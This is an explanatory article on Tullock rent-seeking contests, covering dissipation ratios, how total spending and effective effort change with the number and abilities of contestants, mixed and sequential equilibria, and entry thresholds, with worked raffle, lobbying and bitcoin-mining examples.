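# Rent dissipation and total effort in Tullock contests with many players

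## What a Tullock contest is and what rent dissipation means

A Tullock contest is a model of competition in which rivals spend resources to win a prize, nobody gets the spending back, and each rival's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. The economist Gordon Tullock published it in 1980 with political lobbying in mind. Others have since applied it to election campaigns, lawsuits, wars, research races and promotions at work. Researchers usually want to know how much the rivals will spend in total compared with what the prize is worth.

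The word "rent" comes from the lobbying case. A rent is a gain that someone collects from holding a privilege, such as a monopoly or a scarce import licence, beyond what the same resources would earn elsewhere. Rent seeking is the effort to obtain a rent, which in a contest is the prize. Rivals dissipate a rent when they use up its value competing for it, so rivals who spend a total of $80 on a $100 rent have dissipated 80% of it.

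### A raffle with two ticket buyers

A raffle is a simple example of a Tullock contest. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) uses one with two identical buyers, Alan and Bob. Suppose the prize is worth $100 and tickets cost $1 each. If Alan buys 30 tickets and Bob buys 10, Alan holds three quarters of the tickets and has a 75% chance of winning. His expected payoff (his average net gain if the same raffle ran many times) is his chance of winning times the prize, minus what he spent, or $75 − $30 = $45. Bob's is $25 − $10 = $15.

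Bob could do better, though. Against Alan's 30 tickets, his best purchase is about 25, which raises his expected payoff to about $20. Alan then cuts back to 25 tickets too, because he expects $25 from 25 tickets and $24.55 from 30. Both stop adjusting at this point, because Alan would expect only $23.33 from 35 tickets and $22.50 from 15, and the same is true for Bob. A set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone is a Nash equilibrium, and it is what the theory predicts.

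Each buyer keeps buying until one more $1 ticket adds exactly $1 to expected winnings. Let V be the prize, a Alan's spending and b Bob's spending. One more dollar of tickets adds V × b / (a + b)² to Alan's expected winnings, so he stops when this equals 1. Because the buyers are alike, a equals b, and each spends V/4. Together they spend $50 on a $100 prize. If they had agreed to buy one ticket each, they would have had the same even odds for a total of $2.

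Tullock's version allows any number n of contestants and adds one extra dial. Contestant i spends xᵢ and wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

This formula is the contest success function, the rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. If one rival spends $60 and the other $40, the bigger spender wins 60% of the time with r = 1 (the raffle), 69% with r = 2, and only 55% with r = ½. Each contestant chooses xᵢ to maximize pᵢV − xᵢ. This assumes that contestants care only about their average payoff and have enough money to spend as much as they like.

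Adding up everyone's spending gives total spending, X, and the dissipation ratio is total spending divided by the prize:

D = X / V

In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) give the equilibrium spending of each of two equal contestants as rV/4 when r is at most 2. D therefore rises from 0.5 in the raffle to 1 at r = 2, where the contestants' combined spending equals the value of the prize.

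### From full dissipation to Tullock's doubts

The subject grew out of economists' attempts in the 1950s to measure what monopoly cost society. Their estimates were embarrassingly small. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, reproduces one for the United States in 1929 of 0.07% of national product. Those estimates covered only the purchases that high prices prevented. They treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers to owners, which costs society nothing.

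In a 1967 paper, Tullock objected that firms spend money to become monopolies. A firm would invest $99 in getting rid of its competitors if that earned it $100 of monopoly profit, and its accounts would then show a profit of only $1, which looks harmless. Two journals rejected the paper, one because the argument was supposedly wrong and the other because it was supposedly well known.

Anne Krueger reached the same idea separately in 1974 and named it "rent seeking". *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* describes governments that hand out import licences in proportion to factory capacity, so firms build capacity they have no use for in order to qualify. In Krueger's model, people leave farming to chase licences until the average return from handling imports and chasing licences falls to the farm wage, at which point the wasted labour is worth as much as the rents. She put rents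 at 7.3% of national income in India in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. Henderson notes in an economics encyclopedia that Krueger did not try to estimate how much of these rents people had used up in the chase, so the claim that the waste equals the rents rests on her model.

Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, explicitly made the same assumption, that becoming a monopolist is itself a competitive business and so has an expected profit of zero. If ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000, and together they spend the full $1 million. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, sum up the doctrine as "$1 is spent to capture $1". The doctrine was very convenient because lobbying budgets are hard to find out, while the value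 of a rent is often easier to estimate. But Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, point out that connections, special knowledge and the advantages of incumbency can keep most people out of a contest for a rent. If three firms compete instead of thirty, it is not obvious why profit should fall to zero.

*Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock, 2001), a reprint of the original 1980 chapter, opens by calling full dissipation "not necessarily true" and attributes this to the difference between average and marginal cost. In the raffle, when Alan and Bob hold 25 tickets each, Alan's last $1 ticket adds $1 to his expected winnings, so he has no reason to buy another. But the 50 tickets are worth $2 each on average, because the early tickets added much more than the last one (Alan's first, against Bob's 25, was worth nearly $4). Each buyer stops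 when the last dollar breaks even and keeps a profit on the earlier ones. If Posner's ten firms were playing this raffle, each would stop at $90,000, and their total spending would fall $100,000 short of the prize.

Tullock also thought that rivals might together spend more than the prize. With r = 3, the two-player formula gives spending of $75 each on a $100 prize, a dissipation ratio of 150%. Baye and colleagues showed that these choices are not an equilibrium, because each contestant would expect to win $50 and pay $75, and would do better to spend nothing. When r is above 2, equal rivals have to randomise how much they spend in equilibrium, and their total spending can sometimes exceed the prize but cannot do so on average.

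In equilibrium, total effort X cannot exceed the prize V, as Cornes and Hartley (2002) show for any number of contestants in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*. Anyone can spend nothing and get nothing, so nobody expects a loss. The contestants' expected payoffs sum to V − X, which therefore cannot be negative. Lockard and Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, wrote that total investment could be "much less than the prize or much more" and called the matter an unsolved paradox. The argument rules out "much more" when contestants calculate correctly and are free to stay out.

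### The Tullock paradox

Most economists now use the term "Tullock paradox" for a different, empirical puzzle, which is that people seem to spend far less on lobbying than the favours at stake are worth. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, say Tullock held this view by 1972, at least about the United States. This was awkward for him because it cast doubt on the practical importance of his own idea.

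Some of the gap may come from poor measurement. Governments that hand out rents have little reason to collect figures on them, and Hillman and Ursprung say researchers therefore use proxies, such as the number of lawyers in a population or of fashionable restaurants and golf courses in a capital city. Posner had already suggested that the costs are hard to see because most of them fall on the losers, whose failed campaigns nobody studies. Still, *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* (Leppälä, 2021) reports that direct measures of rent-seeking spending, where they exist, are consistently lower than indirect ones, as one would expect if the theory behind the indirect measures assumes too much dissipation.

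Tullock's favourite explanation for low lobbying was that voters punish visible handouts. A city that wants to do its bus drivers a favour will run half-empty buses on routes that lose money instead of simply raising the drivers' pay, because the extra routes create jobs for drivers and look like public service. The drivers' rent is then smaller than it would be from an open transfer of the same cost, so there is less to compete for. Taxpayers still pay for the empty buses, so on this account low lobbying is not good news, because much of the waste has moved from lobbying into the bus service. Tullock added that members of an interest group are tempted to leave the lobbying to one another.

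Others doubt that the prize is large. Cato Unbound's *Empirical Assumptions about Rents* (2013) accepts that there are rents to gain but puts them at roughly what wealthy people and companies could earn on other investments. Leppälä instead doubts that the lobbyists are rivals, since a steel company seeking a tariff and a farm group seeking a subsidy can both win.

In Leppälä's model, if four groups each seek their own $100 favour in a raffle-like contest (r = 1) and the government grants only one, they spend $75 in total and the dissipation ratio is 75%. If the government loosens the rule so that two groups win on average, total spending rises to $100, but the favours granted are worth $200, so the ratio falls to 50%. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence of low waste unless everyone is competing for a single prize. The contests in the rest of the analysis have a single prize, so the ratio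 and total spending move together as long as V is fixed.

### Money spent and effort produced

Some contestants get more influence or progress than others from the same spending. A lobbyist who went to school with the minister gets further on $1,000 than a stranger does. Cornes and Hartley therefore distinguish a contestant's outlay, the money it spends, from its input, which is what the money produces and what counts towards winning. Total spending, X, is the sum of the outlays. Effective effort, Y, is the sum of the inputs, so it weights each contestant's spending by its ability. A contestant's unit cost, c, is what it must spend to produce one unit of effective effort, so a low unit cost means high ability.

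In the raffle, effective effort is the number of tickets and unit cost is the price of one. Suppose that Alan finds a way to get three tickets for a dollar while Bob still pays full price:

| Price per ticket | Total spending (X) | Effective effort (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Alan $1, Bob $1 | $50.00 | 50 tickets |
| Alan 33 cents, Bob $1 | $37.50 | 75 tickets |

Total spending falls by a quarter and effective effort rises by half, so a claim that some change "increases effort" is incomplete unless it is clear which total is meant. Bob now has poor odds however hard he tries, so he cuts his spending from $25 to $18.75. Alan can cut his to the same amount and still hold three quarters of the tickets. With two contestants and r = 1, Cornes and Hartley's formula gives a dissipation ratio of 2c₁c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)², which is at most one half and shrinks towards zero as the two unit costs move apart.

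### Who cares how many rivals there are

Krueger concluded that a society can generally prevent the loss from rent seeking only by restricting entry, which limits the number of contestants. Whether that is good advice depends on what one wants from the contest.

Contest organisers usually want effort. A charity running a raffle wants total spending on tickets because it is raising money, while a foundation offering a research prize wants effective effort and would be glad if it took little spending. Either might welcome another contestant for the extra effort.

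An economist studying lobbying counts the same spending as waste, although not all of it is lost. In Posner's example, airlines that could not legally compete on price competed on service instead, which passengers valued, but at less than it cost. Posner and Krueger both argue that even bribes, which look like a pure transfer, lead to waste because people use up resources competing for the jobs in which officials collect them.

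A third person may worry about how the race affects everyone else. If several developers are racing towards a powerful and dangerous technology, their effort may bring a catastrophe closer, and that matters more to this person than the money they waste. This person looks at effective effort, which is the progress the spending produces, and may also care how carefully the developers work and which of them is ahead.

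The three can disagree about a single event. When Alan gets his cheap tickets, the charity loses $12.50 of income, the economist sees $12.50 less waste, and anyone who fears the technology sees it arriving faster. Adding a rival can divide them in the same way, so the effect has to be worked out in stages. The first stage is to find out who competes, since contestants matter only if they spend. Total spending and effective effort follow from that. The next stage is to check whether the answer holds under other winning rules, with limited budgets, with contestants who dislike risk, and for real people in laboratories and markets. It is safe to apply the answer to a race for advanced AI in which leaked technology turns weak contestants into serious rivals only after these checks.

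## Calculating total effort when all contestants are alike

Alan and Bob each stopped buying tickets when one more dollar's worth added exactly a dollar to their expected winnings. We can use the same condition to find how much each contestant spends, for any number of contestants and any decisiveness, as long as the contestants are alike, meaning that they have the same unit cost and value the prize equally. For now, we also assume that they all choose their spending at the same time.

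Take one of n contestants and suppose that each of the others spends z. If this contestant spends x, its chance of winning is

p = xʳ / (xʳ + (n − 1)zʳ)

One more dollar raises this chance by

r(n − 1)xʳ⁻¹zʳ / (xʳ + (n − 1)zʳ)²

and the contestant stops when this gain, multiplied by the prize V, equals 1. Because the contestants are alike, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount, so that z = x. Most of the powers of x then cancel, which leaves r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1. Each contestant's spending is therefore

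x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Multiplying by n gives total spending, and dividing that by V gives the dissipation ratio:

D = r(n − 1) / n

With n = 2 this is the rV/4 each that Baye and colleagues found. When r is at most 1, there is no other equilibrium, as Cornes and Hartley show. For a $100 prize and r = 1, the results are:

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
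| 2 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 3 | $22.22 | $66.67 | $11.11 |
| 4 | $18.75 | $75.00 | $6.25 |
| 5 | $16.00 | $80.00 | $4.00 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $90.00 | $1.00 |

As more contestants enter, each spends less, but the total still rises (under some other winning rules it can fall). Most of the rise comes early. The third contestant adds $16.67 to the total, the fourth $8.33 and the fifth $5. The next five together add $10, and all contestants after the tenth together add at most another $10.

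A new contestant raises total spending by less than it spends, because the incumbents cut back. When a third buyer joins Alan and Bob and spends $22.22, they each cut their spending by $2.78, which offsets a quarter of the third buyer's spending. When a tenth contestant joins, the incumbents' cuts offset almost 90% of the newcomer's spending.

The reason is how each contestant responds to its rivals' spending. If the rivals spend T in total, a contestant's best reply in the raffle is √(TV) − T, which rises until T reaches a quarter of the prize and then falls. With two buyers, each faces exactly $25 of rival spending, the level at which the best reply is largest. If more buyers enter, the original two each spend less, because their chance of winning no longer justifies spending as much.

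Unit cost does not appear in the formula. If ticket prices halve for everyone, nobody gains an advantage, so each contestant spends the same amount as before and gets twice as many tickets. An improvement shared by every contestant therefore raises effective effort but does not change total spending.

### What happens in a very large contest

As the number of contestants grows, total spending approaches the whole prize when r = 1, the full dissipation that Posner assumed, but only half the prize when r = ½. Cornes and Hartley explain the difference by replacing xʳ with a more general production function, f(x), which turns a contestant's spending into input with constant or diminishing returns.

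Dissipation then depends on the elasticity of this function, which is the percentage by which input rises when spending rises by 1%. For xʳ the elasticity is r at every level of spending, but for other functions it varies. Cornes and Hartley's formula for identical contestants is

D = (1 − 1/n) × the elasticity of f at the amount each contestant spends

Total spending cannot exceed the prize, so the amount each contestant spends shrinks towards zero as n grows. D therefore tends to the elasticity at zero spending.

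That elasticity is 1 whenever the first bit of spending buys input at a finite rate. Close to zero, a smooth curve with a finite slope is nearly a straight line, so doubling a tiny outlay roughly doubles the input, as it does in the raffle. When r = ½, input is the square root of spending, and the curve's slope at zero is infinite. One cent then buys a tenth as much input as a dollar. In a huge contest, everyone spends a little because the first cents buy so much input, but they have little reason to spend much more. Together they spend only about half the prize.

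A small change to the function can undo this. Cornes and Hartley consider functions of the form √(x + k) − √k, which is the square root with its steepest part removed. The limit of D is ½ if k is zero and 1 if k is any positive number at all. For a $100 prize, their formula gives these dissipation ratios:

| Contestants | k = 0 | k = $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 10 | 45% | 62% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 86% |
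| 1,000 | 50% | 98% |

Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, argue that the infinite slope is economically implausible because it implies that everyone finds it worth spending something, however poor their odds. This seems right for most real contests, since a lobbyist's first cent does little to influence a minister. If so, the Tullock formula with r below 1 understates spending in large contests, and by more as the number of contestants grows.

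Each additional unit of effort can also cost a contestant more than the last. Lahkar and Sultana (2023) approximate contests with large populations and find that D is the elasticity of effort's impact divided by the elasticity of its cost. Suppose that doubling an effort doubles its impact but quadruples its cost. The elasticities are then 1 and 2, so D is 1/2, and the total cost of effort in a very large population is half the prize.

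### When big efforts pay more than proportionally

With r above 1, doubling an effort more than doubles its weight, and the formula eventually breaks down. Each contestant's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus its spending:

(V / n) × (1 − r(n − 1)/n)

Each contestant's expected payoff is negative when r is greater than n/(n − 1), and a contestant who expects a loss would do better to spend nothing. The symmetric choices are therefore an equilibrium only up to that value. *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2007) shows this step by step. The maximum r is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten, so with many contestants, even slightly increasing returns are enough to make the formula fail.

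At r = 1.5, three contestants spend $33.33 each, which adds up to the whole $100 prize, and expect to break even. For four contestants, the formula gives $28.13 each, or $112.50 in total. Each would lose a little over $3 on average, so four contestants cannot all be active in equilibrium. If three are already spending $33.33 each, the fourth does best to stay out. Cornes and Hartley show that at most r/(r − 1) contestants can be active when all of them have the same r above 1.

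At r = 1.5, at most three contestants can be active, but there is also an equilibrium with only two. Suppose that two contestants spend $37.50 each. A third who spends $25 has a 21% chance of winning and loses $3.61 on average, and any other positive amount also loses money on average. The other contestants therefore spend nothing, however many there are, and total effort is only 75% of the prize. With forty potential contestants, total effort can be $75 or $100, depending on whether two or three are active.

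A more decisive contest also does not always use up more of the prize. At r = 1.5, three contestants are active and together spend 100% of the prize's value. At r = 1.6, only two can be active, and they spend 80%. At r = 2, there are still two active contestants, but they spend 100%.

Cornes and Hartley warn that these results assume a lot of coordination. Identical contestants need some way to settle who competes and who stays out, and the model doesn't provide one. When r is above 2, even coordination would not help, because contestants then have to randomise.

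### Spending at random

A contestant follows a mixed strategy when it picks its spending at random, using probabilities set in advance. In equilibrium, every amount it might pick has the same expected payoff, because otherwise it would stop picking the worse ones.

*Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart 2014) works out how two contestants randomize their spending when r is above 2 but finite. With r = 3 and a $100 prize, each spends $60.11 with 79% probability, $14.35 with 14%, $4.70 with 4%, and smaller amounts otherwise. Ewerhart describes the amounts in between as halfhearted. A bid of $40, for example, is too small to do well against $60.11 and needlessly large against $14.35.

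About 63% of the time, both contestants pick $60.11, for a total of $120.22 spent on a $100 prize. Otherwise, their total is less than $75. The average total is exactly $100, the most that contestants who can stay out will spend on average.

When both contestants spend $60.11, each loses $10.11 on average. But a contestant who spends $60.11 against a rival's $14.35 wins almost 99% of the time and gains nearly $39 on average, which makes up for the losses against rivals who also spend $60.11.

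Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculate the probability that total spending exceeds the prize in the all-pay case, where r is infinite and the biggest spender always wins. It is 0.50 with two contestants and falls to 0.44 as their number grows without limit.

With two contestants, each is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and the value of the prize, so their combined spending exceeds its value half the time. With ten contestants, each spends less than $1 on a $100 prize about 60% of the time and occasionally spends most of the prize's value.

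Ewerhart finds that overspending is more likely at some lower values of r than in the all-pay case. Just above r = 2, each of the two contestants almost always spends slightly more than half of the prize, so their combined spending nearly always exceeds its value. A lobbying battle that costs more than the favour was worth is therefore weak evidence that the lobbyists miscalculated. To find out, one would have to check whether lobbyists lose money on average over many battles.

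With strongly increasing returns, adding potential contestants can reduce total spending. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues study contests in which every participant must spend at least a minimum amount. When r is above n/(n − 1), contestants decide at random whether to enter. At r = 3 and with a $100 prize, their equations imply that each of two contestants enters 80% of the time and spends $60 when it does, so the total averages $96. The average falls to about $90 with three potential contestants and to about $78 with a very large number.

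Average total spending falls short of the prize because sometimes nobody enters and the prize goes unclaimed. This happens 4% of the time with two contestants and about 22% of the time with very many. If the prize is a useful discovery, society loses it in those cases. The contestants still only break even on average, and Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues show that average total spending and the average value of unclaimed prizes always add up to the full prize.

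This result depends on the assumption of a minimum outlay. Without a minimum, someone could spend a few cents in the hope that nobody else would enter. The assumption is reasonable for drug research, where a few cents achieve nothing, but less so for a contest in which a letter to an official might occasionally work.

### Counting the cost of getting in

The formula takes the number of contestants as given and does not explain what determines it. If expensive entry limits the number, the cost of entry is also part of what the contest uses up. Cornes and Hartley add a fee that each contestant pays before competing and cannot recover. It could be a literal fee or the cost of setting up a laboratory or an office in the capital. Potential contestants decide in turn whether to enter, and they keep entering as long as the expected payoff covers the fee.

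In the $100 raffle, four contestants expect a profit of $6.25 each before any entry fee, and five expect $4 each. If exactly four enter, the fee must therefore be more than $4 and at most $6.25. The four fees add between $16 and $25 to the $75 that the contestants spend on tickets, so the true dissipation ratio is at least 91% and could be 100%. Fees add much more at r = ½, because four contestants spend only 37.5% of the prize on the contest itself, which leaves them more profit and makes them willing to pay higher fees. Cornes and Hartley put the ratio with fees included at 85.5% or more.

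Even tiny entry fees can matter, because more people enter and pay them. Suppose the prize is $100 and the fee is one cent. With r = 1, 100 contestants enter, spend $99 on the contest and pay $1 in fees. With r = ½, about 5,000 enter, spend about $50 and pay about $50 in fees. Cornes and Hartley prove that in both cases, spending and fees together approach the whole prize as the fee falls towards zero. The old doctrine that people spend a dollar to capture a dollar is therefore a better guide to contests that anyone can enter than Tullock's formula suggests, at least if plenty of equally able people are waiting to enter.

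Counting fees also changes how one more contestant affects the total. If the raffle's entry fee falls from $5 to $3, a fifth contestant joins the first four. Spending on tickets rises from $75 to $80, but the fees fall from $20 to $15, so the contestants use up $95 either way. The fifth contestant therefore makes no difference to an economist concerned about waste, but matters to someone concerned about effective effort, which includes the extra $5 spent on tickets but not the fees.

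### Seeing what others have spent

So far contestants have chosen their spending without seeing anyone else's, but in practice some rivals commit early and in public. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2024) analyses raffle-like contests (r = 1) in which each contestant spends once and later contestants can see what earlier ones spent.

Two contestants competing for a $100 prize each spend $25, whether they move simultaneously or one after the other. When three contestants move one after another and can see the efforts already made, they spend a total of $78.87. That is much more than the $66.67 that three contestants spend when they choose simultaneously and, as Hinnosaar points out, more than the $75 that four spend.

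The first contestant spends $35.91, the second $26.29 and the third $16.67. The early ones spend heavily because doing so discourages the later ones. If the first two have spent $44.44 between them, as they would in the simultaneous raffle, and the second then spends another dollar, the third will spend about 25 cents less. This makes the extra dollar more attractive to the second than it would be if the third could not see it. Total spending rises because the third cuts back by less than the extra dollar.

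The first contestant does better than the other two but worse than it would in a simultaneous raffle. Its expected payoff is $9.62, compared with $11.11 for each of three contestants who cannot see the others' spending. Neither difference arises in a two-player raffle, because the second contestant starts at the peak of its best-reply curve, where a slightly larger effort by the first has almost no effect on its reply. The first therefore gains nothing from trying to discourage it.

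Partial visibility also raises total effort. If one contestant goes first and the other two then choose simultaneously, Hinnosaar's method gives a total of $75, the same as in a simultaneous raffle with four contestants. The total is also $75 if two go first and one follows. In bigger contests, visibility can have a much larger effect than the number of contestants. Hinnosaar finds that 5 contestants moving in turn spend more than 24 moving simultaneously, and that 14 moving in turn spend more than 16,000 moving simultaneously. The unspent part of the prize is V/n in a simultaneous raffle, but in a fully sequential one it shrinks exponentially as contestants join.

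Adding a contestant still raises total effort if everyone else's place in the sequence stays the same. The number of contestants alone is a misleading guide to total effort when comparing contests in which rivals know different amounts about each other. Hinnosaar concludes that a government should hide lobbyists' efforts from one another to reduce wasteful lobbying, while the organiser of a research contest should publish a leaderboard. This advice assumes that each contestant chooses an effort only once. A lobbyist who can spend more next month has not really committed to any amount, so rivals have less reason to be discouraged by what they have seen so far.

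## Working out who competes when abilities differ

In the previous section every contestant paid the same price for effort. When prices differ, some potential rivals do best to spend nothing. Suppose that Alan and Bob pay $1 a ticket and have bought 25 each, and that Carol, who would have to pay $2.50 a ticket, is considering joining. Carol's first ticket for the $100 prize would add $1.96 to her expected winnings and later ones would add less, so she stays out because she would lose money on every ticket. At $1.50 a ticket, she would buy some.

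While Carol stays out, Alan and Bob spend exactly what they would if she did not exist. Counting potential rivals is therefore of little use without finding out which are active, that is, which spend a positive amount in equilibrium.

### The share function

With ten contestants who all have different unit costs, comparing best replies means solving ten equations at once. Cornes and Hartley avoid this by starting from the total. Suppose that total effective effort (the number of tickets sold) is Y and that a contestant holds a share s of it. One more ticket adds V(1 − s)/Y to this contestant's expected winnings. The ticket itself is worth V/Y, but it also makes the contestant's other tickets worth slightly less, and the more of them it holds, the more this matters. The contestant stops buying when the gain equals its unit cost, c. Solving for s gives the share function for r = 1:

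s = 1 − cY/V, or zero if that is negative

The share is also the contestant's chance of winning. It is close to 1 when Y is tiny, falls in a straight line as Y grows, and reaches zero at Y = V/c, which Cornes and Hartley call the dropout point.

In equilibrium the shares must add up to one. In the earlier example, where Alan pays 33 cents a ticket and Bob pays $1, their shares are 1 − Y/300 and 1 − Y/100. These add up to one when Y is 75, which gives Alan 75% of the tickets and Bob 25%.

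This method also shows that there is exactly one equilibrium when r = 1. When Y is tiny, every share is close to 1, so the shares sum to more than 1. As Y grows, the sum falls continuously to zero, so it equals 1 exactly once. Cornes and Hartley extend the argument to contestants with diminishing returns, whose share functions are curved but also fall steadily.

The cutoff for competing is V/Y, the average value of a ticket. A contestant is active if its unit cost is below the cutoff, and its share is the percentage by which its cost is below the cutoff. In the example the cutoff is $1.33, and Alan's cost of 33 cents is 75% below that, so his share is 75%. A contestant with share s has an expected payoff of Vs², which is $56.25 for Alan and $6.25 for Bob.

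With only two contestants, the cutoff is the sum of their unit costs, so both are active however weak one is. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, point out that contestants can stay out only when there are at least three. The weakest of three stays out if its unit cost is at least the sum of the other two unit costs. If Alan and Bob each pay $1 a ticket, Carol competes at $1.50, but she stays out if Alan's price falls to 33 cents.

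### Admitting contestants one at a time

To add up the shares, one has to know whose share is positive, which depends on the total that one is trying to find. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved the model for any number of unequal contestants with r = 1. The resulting procedure is to line the contestants up from the lowest unit cost to the highest and admit the k-th if

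(k − 1)cₖ < c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

The condition comes from the share function. If the first k contestants are active, their shares add up to k − (c₁ + … + cₖ)Y/V. Setting this sum equal to one gives a cost cutoff of (c₁ + … + cₖ)/(k − 1), and the k-th contestant's cost has to be below it. The first two contestants always pass. Once one fails, everyone with a higher cost fails too.

Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2009), in *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games*, give an example with unit costs of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. The fourth contestant passes because 3 × 4 = 12 is less than the sum of the costs, 12.5. If its cost is 4.5 instead, 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 is more than the new sum of 13, so it drops out. For a $100 prize and costs in dollars, the share function gives these results:

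| Unit cost | Share if the fourth pays $4 | Expected payoff if the fourth pays $4 | Share if the fourth pays $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 52% | $27.04 | 52.9% |
| $3.00 | 28% | $7.84 | 29.4% |
| $3.50 | 16% | $2.56 | 17.6% |
| Fourth contestant | 4% | $0.16 | 0% |

The fourth contestant was never doing well. At $4 a ticket, it spends $3.84 to make an average profit of 16 cents.

Franke and colleagues also prove a quick check for ruling contestants out: anyone whose unit cost is at least the sum of the two lowest unit costs stays inactive. In the example that sum is 5, so the check does not rule out the contestant with a cost of 4.5, who stays out anyway. The check leaves out the effort of the third contestant, which also makes tickets less valuable.

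Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, put the full test in a form that is easier to do in one's head. It adds up the percentages by which each lower-cost rival's cost is below the contestant's own, and the contestant competes only if the total is less than 100. For the contestant with a cost of 4, the total is 50 + 25 + 12.5 = 87.5. For a cost of 4.5, it is about 56 + 33 + 22 = 111. A contestant can be shut out by two rivals with half its costs or by ten whose costs are only 10% lower.

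Arnosti and Weinberg use this test to explain why a few organisations do most bitcoin mining. Miners run computers for a chance at rewards of a fixed size, and each wins roughly in proportion to its computing power. Many pay very different prices for electricity. In one example, the miners' unit costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so every miner's cost is less than twice the lowest. Only seven miners compete, however many there are, and the two with the lowest costs have about two thirds of the computing power.

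Arnosti and Weinberg cite an estimate that eleven large organisations controlled more than half of the world's mining power. This concentration fits the model, but it doesn't by itself show that electricity prices are responsible, because Arnosti and Weinberg also show that economies of scale would concentrate mining even if everyone faced the same prices.

A contest can also be very unequal even when many contestants are active. In another of their examples, the miners' unit costs are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with the gap to 1 halving each time. Every miner is active, but the first has at least half of the computing power, and the first two have at least three quarters.

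### How good a newcomer has to be

Suppose that n equal incumbents each have a unit cost of 1. Their shares add up to n(1 − Y/V), which equals one when the cutoff V/Y is n/(n − 1). A newcomer competes only if its unit cost is below this bar:

| Incumbents | Newcomer's unit cost must be below | Largest cost disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 25% |
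| 10 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1% |

A newcomer can profit only if its cost of effort, relative to the incumbents' cost, is less than the prize divided by their total spending. Four incumbents spend $75 on a $100 prize, so each dollar they spend brings back $1.33 on average. A newcomer that pays $1.33 for the effort they get for $1 therefore cannot make a profit. Total spending rises with the number of incumbents, so a weaker rival needs costs closer to theirs to compete.

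If a rival cuts its unit cost but stays above the threshold for competing, the contest doesn't change. With three incumbents, a weak rival that cuts its unit cost from 2 to 1.6 still spends nothing. If it then cuts its cost to 1.4, it starts to compete. A technology leak may therefore matter a great deal to one weak rival and not at all to another.

A newcomer whose cost is just below the cutoff for competing has only a small chance of winning. Against four incumbents, a newcomer with a unit cost of 1.25 has a 4.8% chance, while one with a unit cost of 1.1 has a 13.7% chance.

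The n/(n − 1) bar also ignores entry costs, so it is best read as the most generous case. Suppose four incumbents are competing for a $100 prize and a newcomer would have to pay a $1 entry fee. If the newcomer's share of total effort would be s, its expected payoff before the fee is 100s². It therefore needs a share of at least 10%, which requires a unit cost of about 1.16 or less. A fee worth 1% of the prize thus cuts the largest cost disadvantage the newcomer can have from 33% to about 16%.

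### Contestants who want the prize less

A contestant may also stay out because it values the prize less than others do. Multiplying all of a contestant's gains and costs by the same positive number doesn't change its best choice, so only the ratio of unit cost to valuation matters. A contestant who values the prize half as much as the others will choose the same effort as one who values it equally but has twice their unit cost.

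If tickets cost everyone $1, a newcomer competes only if the prize is worth more to them than the incumbents' total spending. Two incumbents who value the prize at $100 spend $50 between them, so a newcomer who values it at $40 stays out and one who values it at $60 competes. With ten such incumbents, a newcomer has to value the prize at more than $90.

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, use differences in valuation to explain why many lobbying contests attract few groups and why those groups spend little compared with what is at stake. Those who would gain less stay out, so the remaining lobbyists face less competition. This is one possible answer to the Tullock paradox, but it works only if few groups have a lot to gain. If ten companies would each gain $100 million from a tariff, having a hundred others that would gain less does not reduce spending.

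Valuations are also easier to manipulate than costs. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator whose subordinates compete against an outside rival, and who can tell each subordinate how much the prize is worth. Suppose the prize is really worth $100 and two subordinates have unit costs of $1 and $4. An outsider with a unit cost of $4.50 would normally compete, because that is less than the subordinates' combined $5. If the coordinator promises the lower-cost subordinate $75 for winning and the other $150, the paper's formula implies that the outsider needs a cost below $4, so it stays out. The promises cost the coordinator nothing extra on average, because the lower-cost subordinate wins twice as often. Deterring the outsider this way depends on it knowing how hard the subordinates will now compete.

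*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the participation rule based on valuations to work out how much effort workers will put into online contests, such as logo design competitions. The rule implies that even when a platform signs up many workers, some may not try at all.

### Very large contests

When r = 1 and there are enough contestants of the most able type, everyone else drops out. The number needed depends on how much more the next type pays for a ticket. If the most able type pays $1 a ticket and the next pays $1.10, eleven contestants of the most able type are enough to shut out the rest. If the next type pays $1.01, it takes 101. Cornes and Hartley show that as the most able contestants grow in number, they together spend nearly the full value of the prize, just as identical rivals would.

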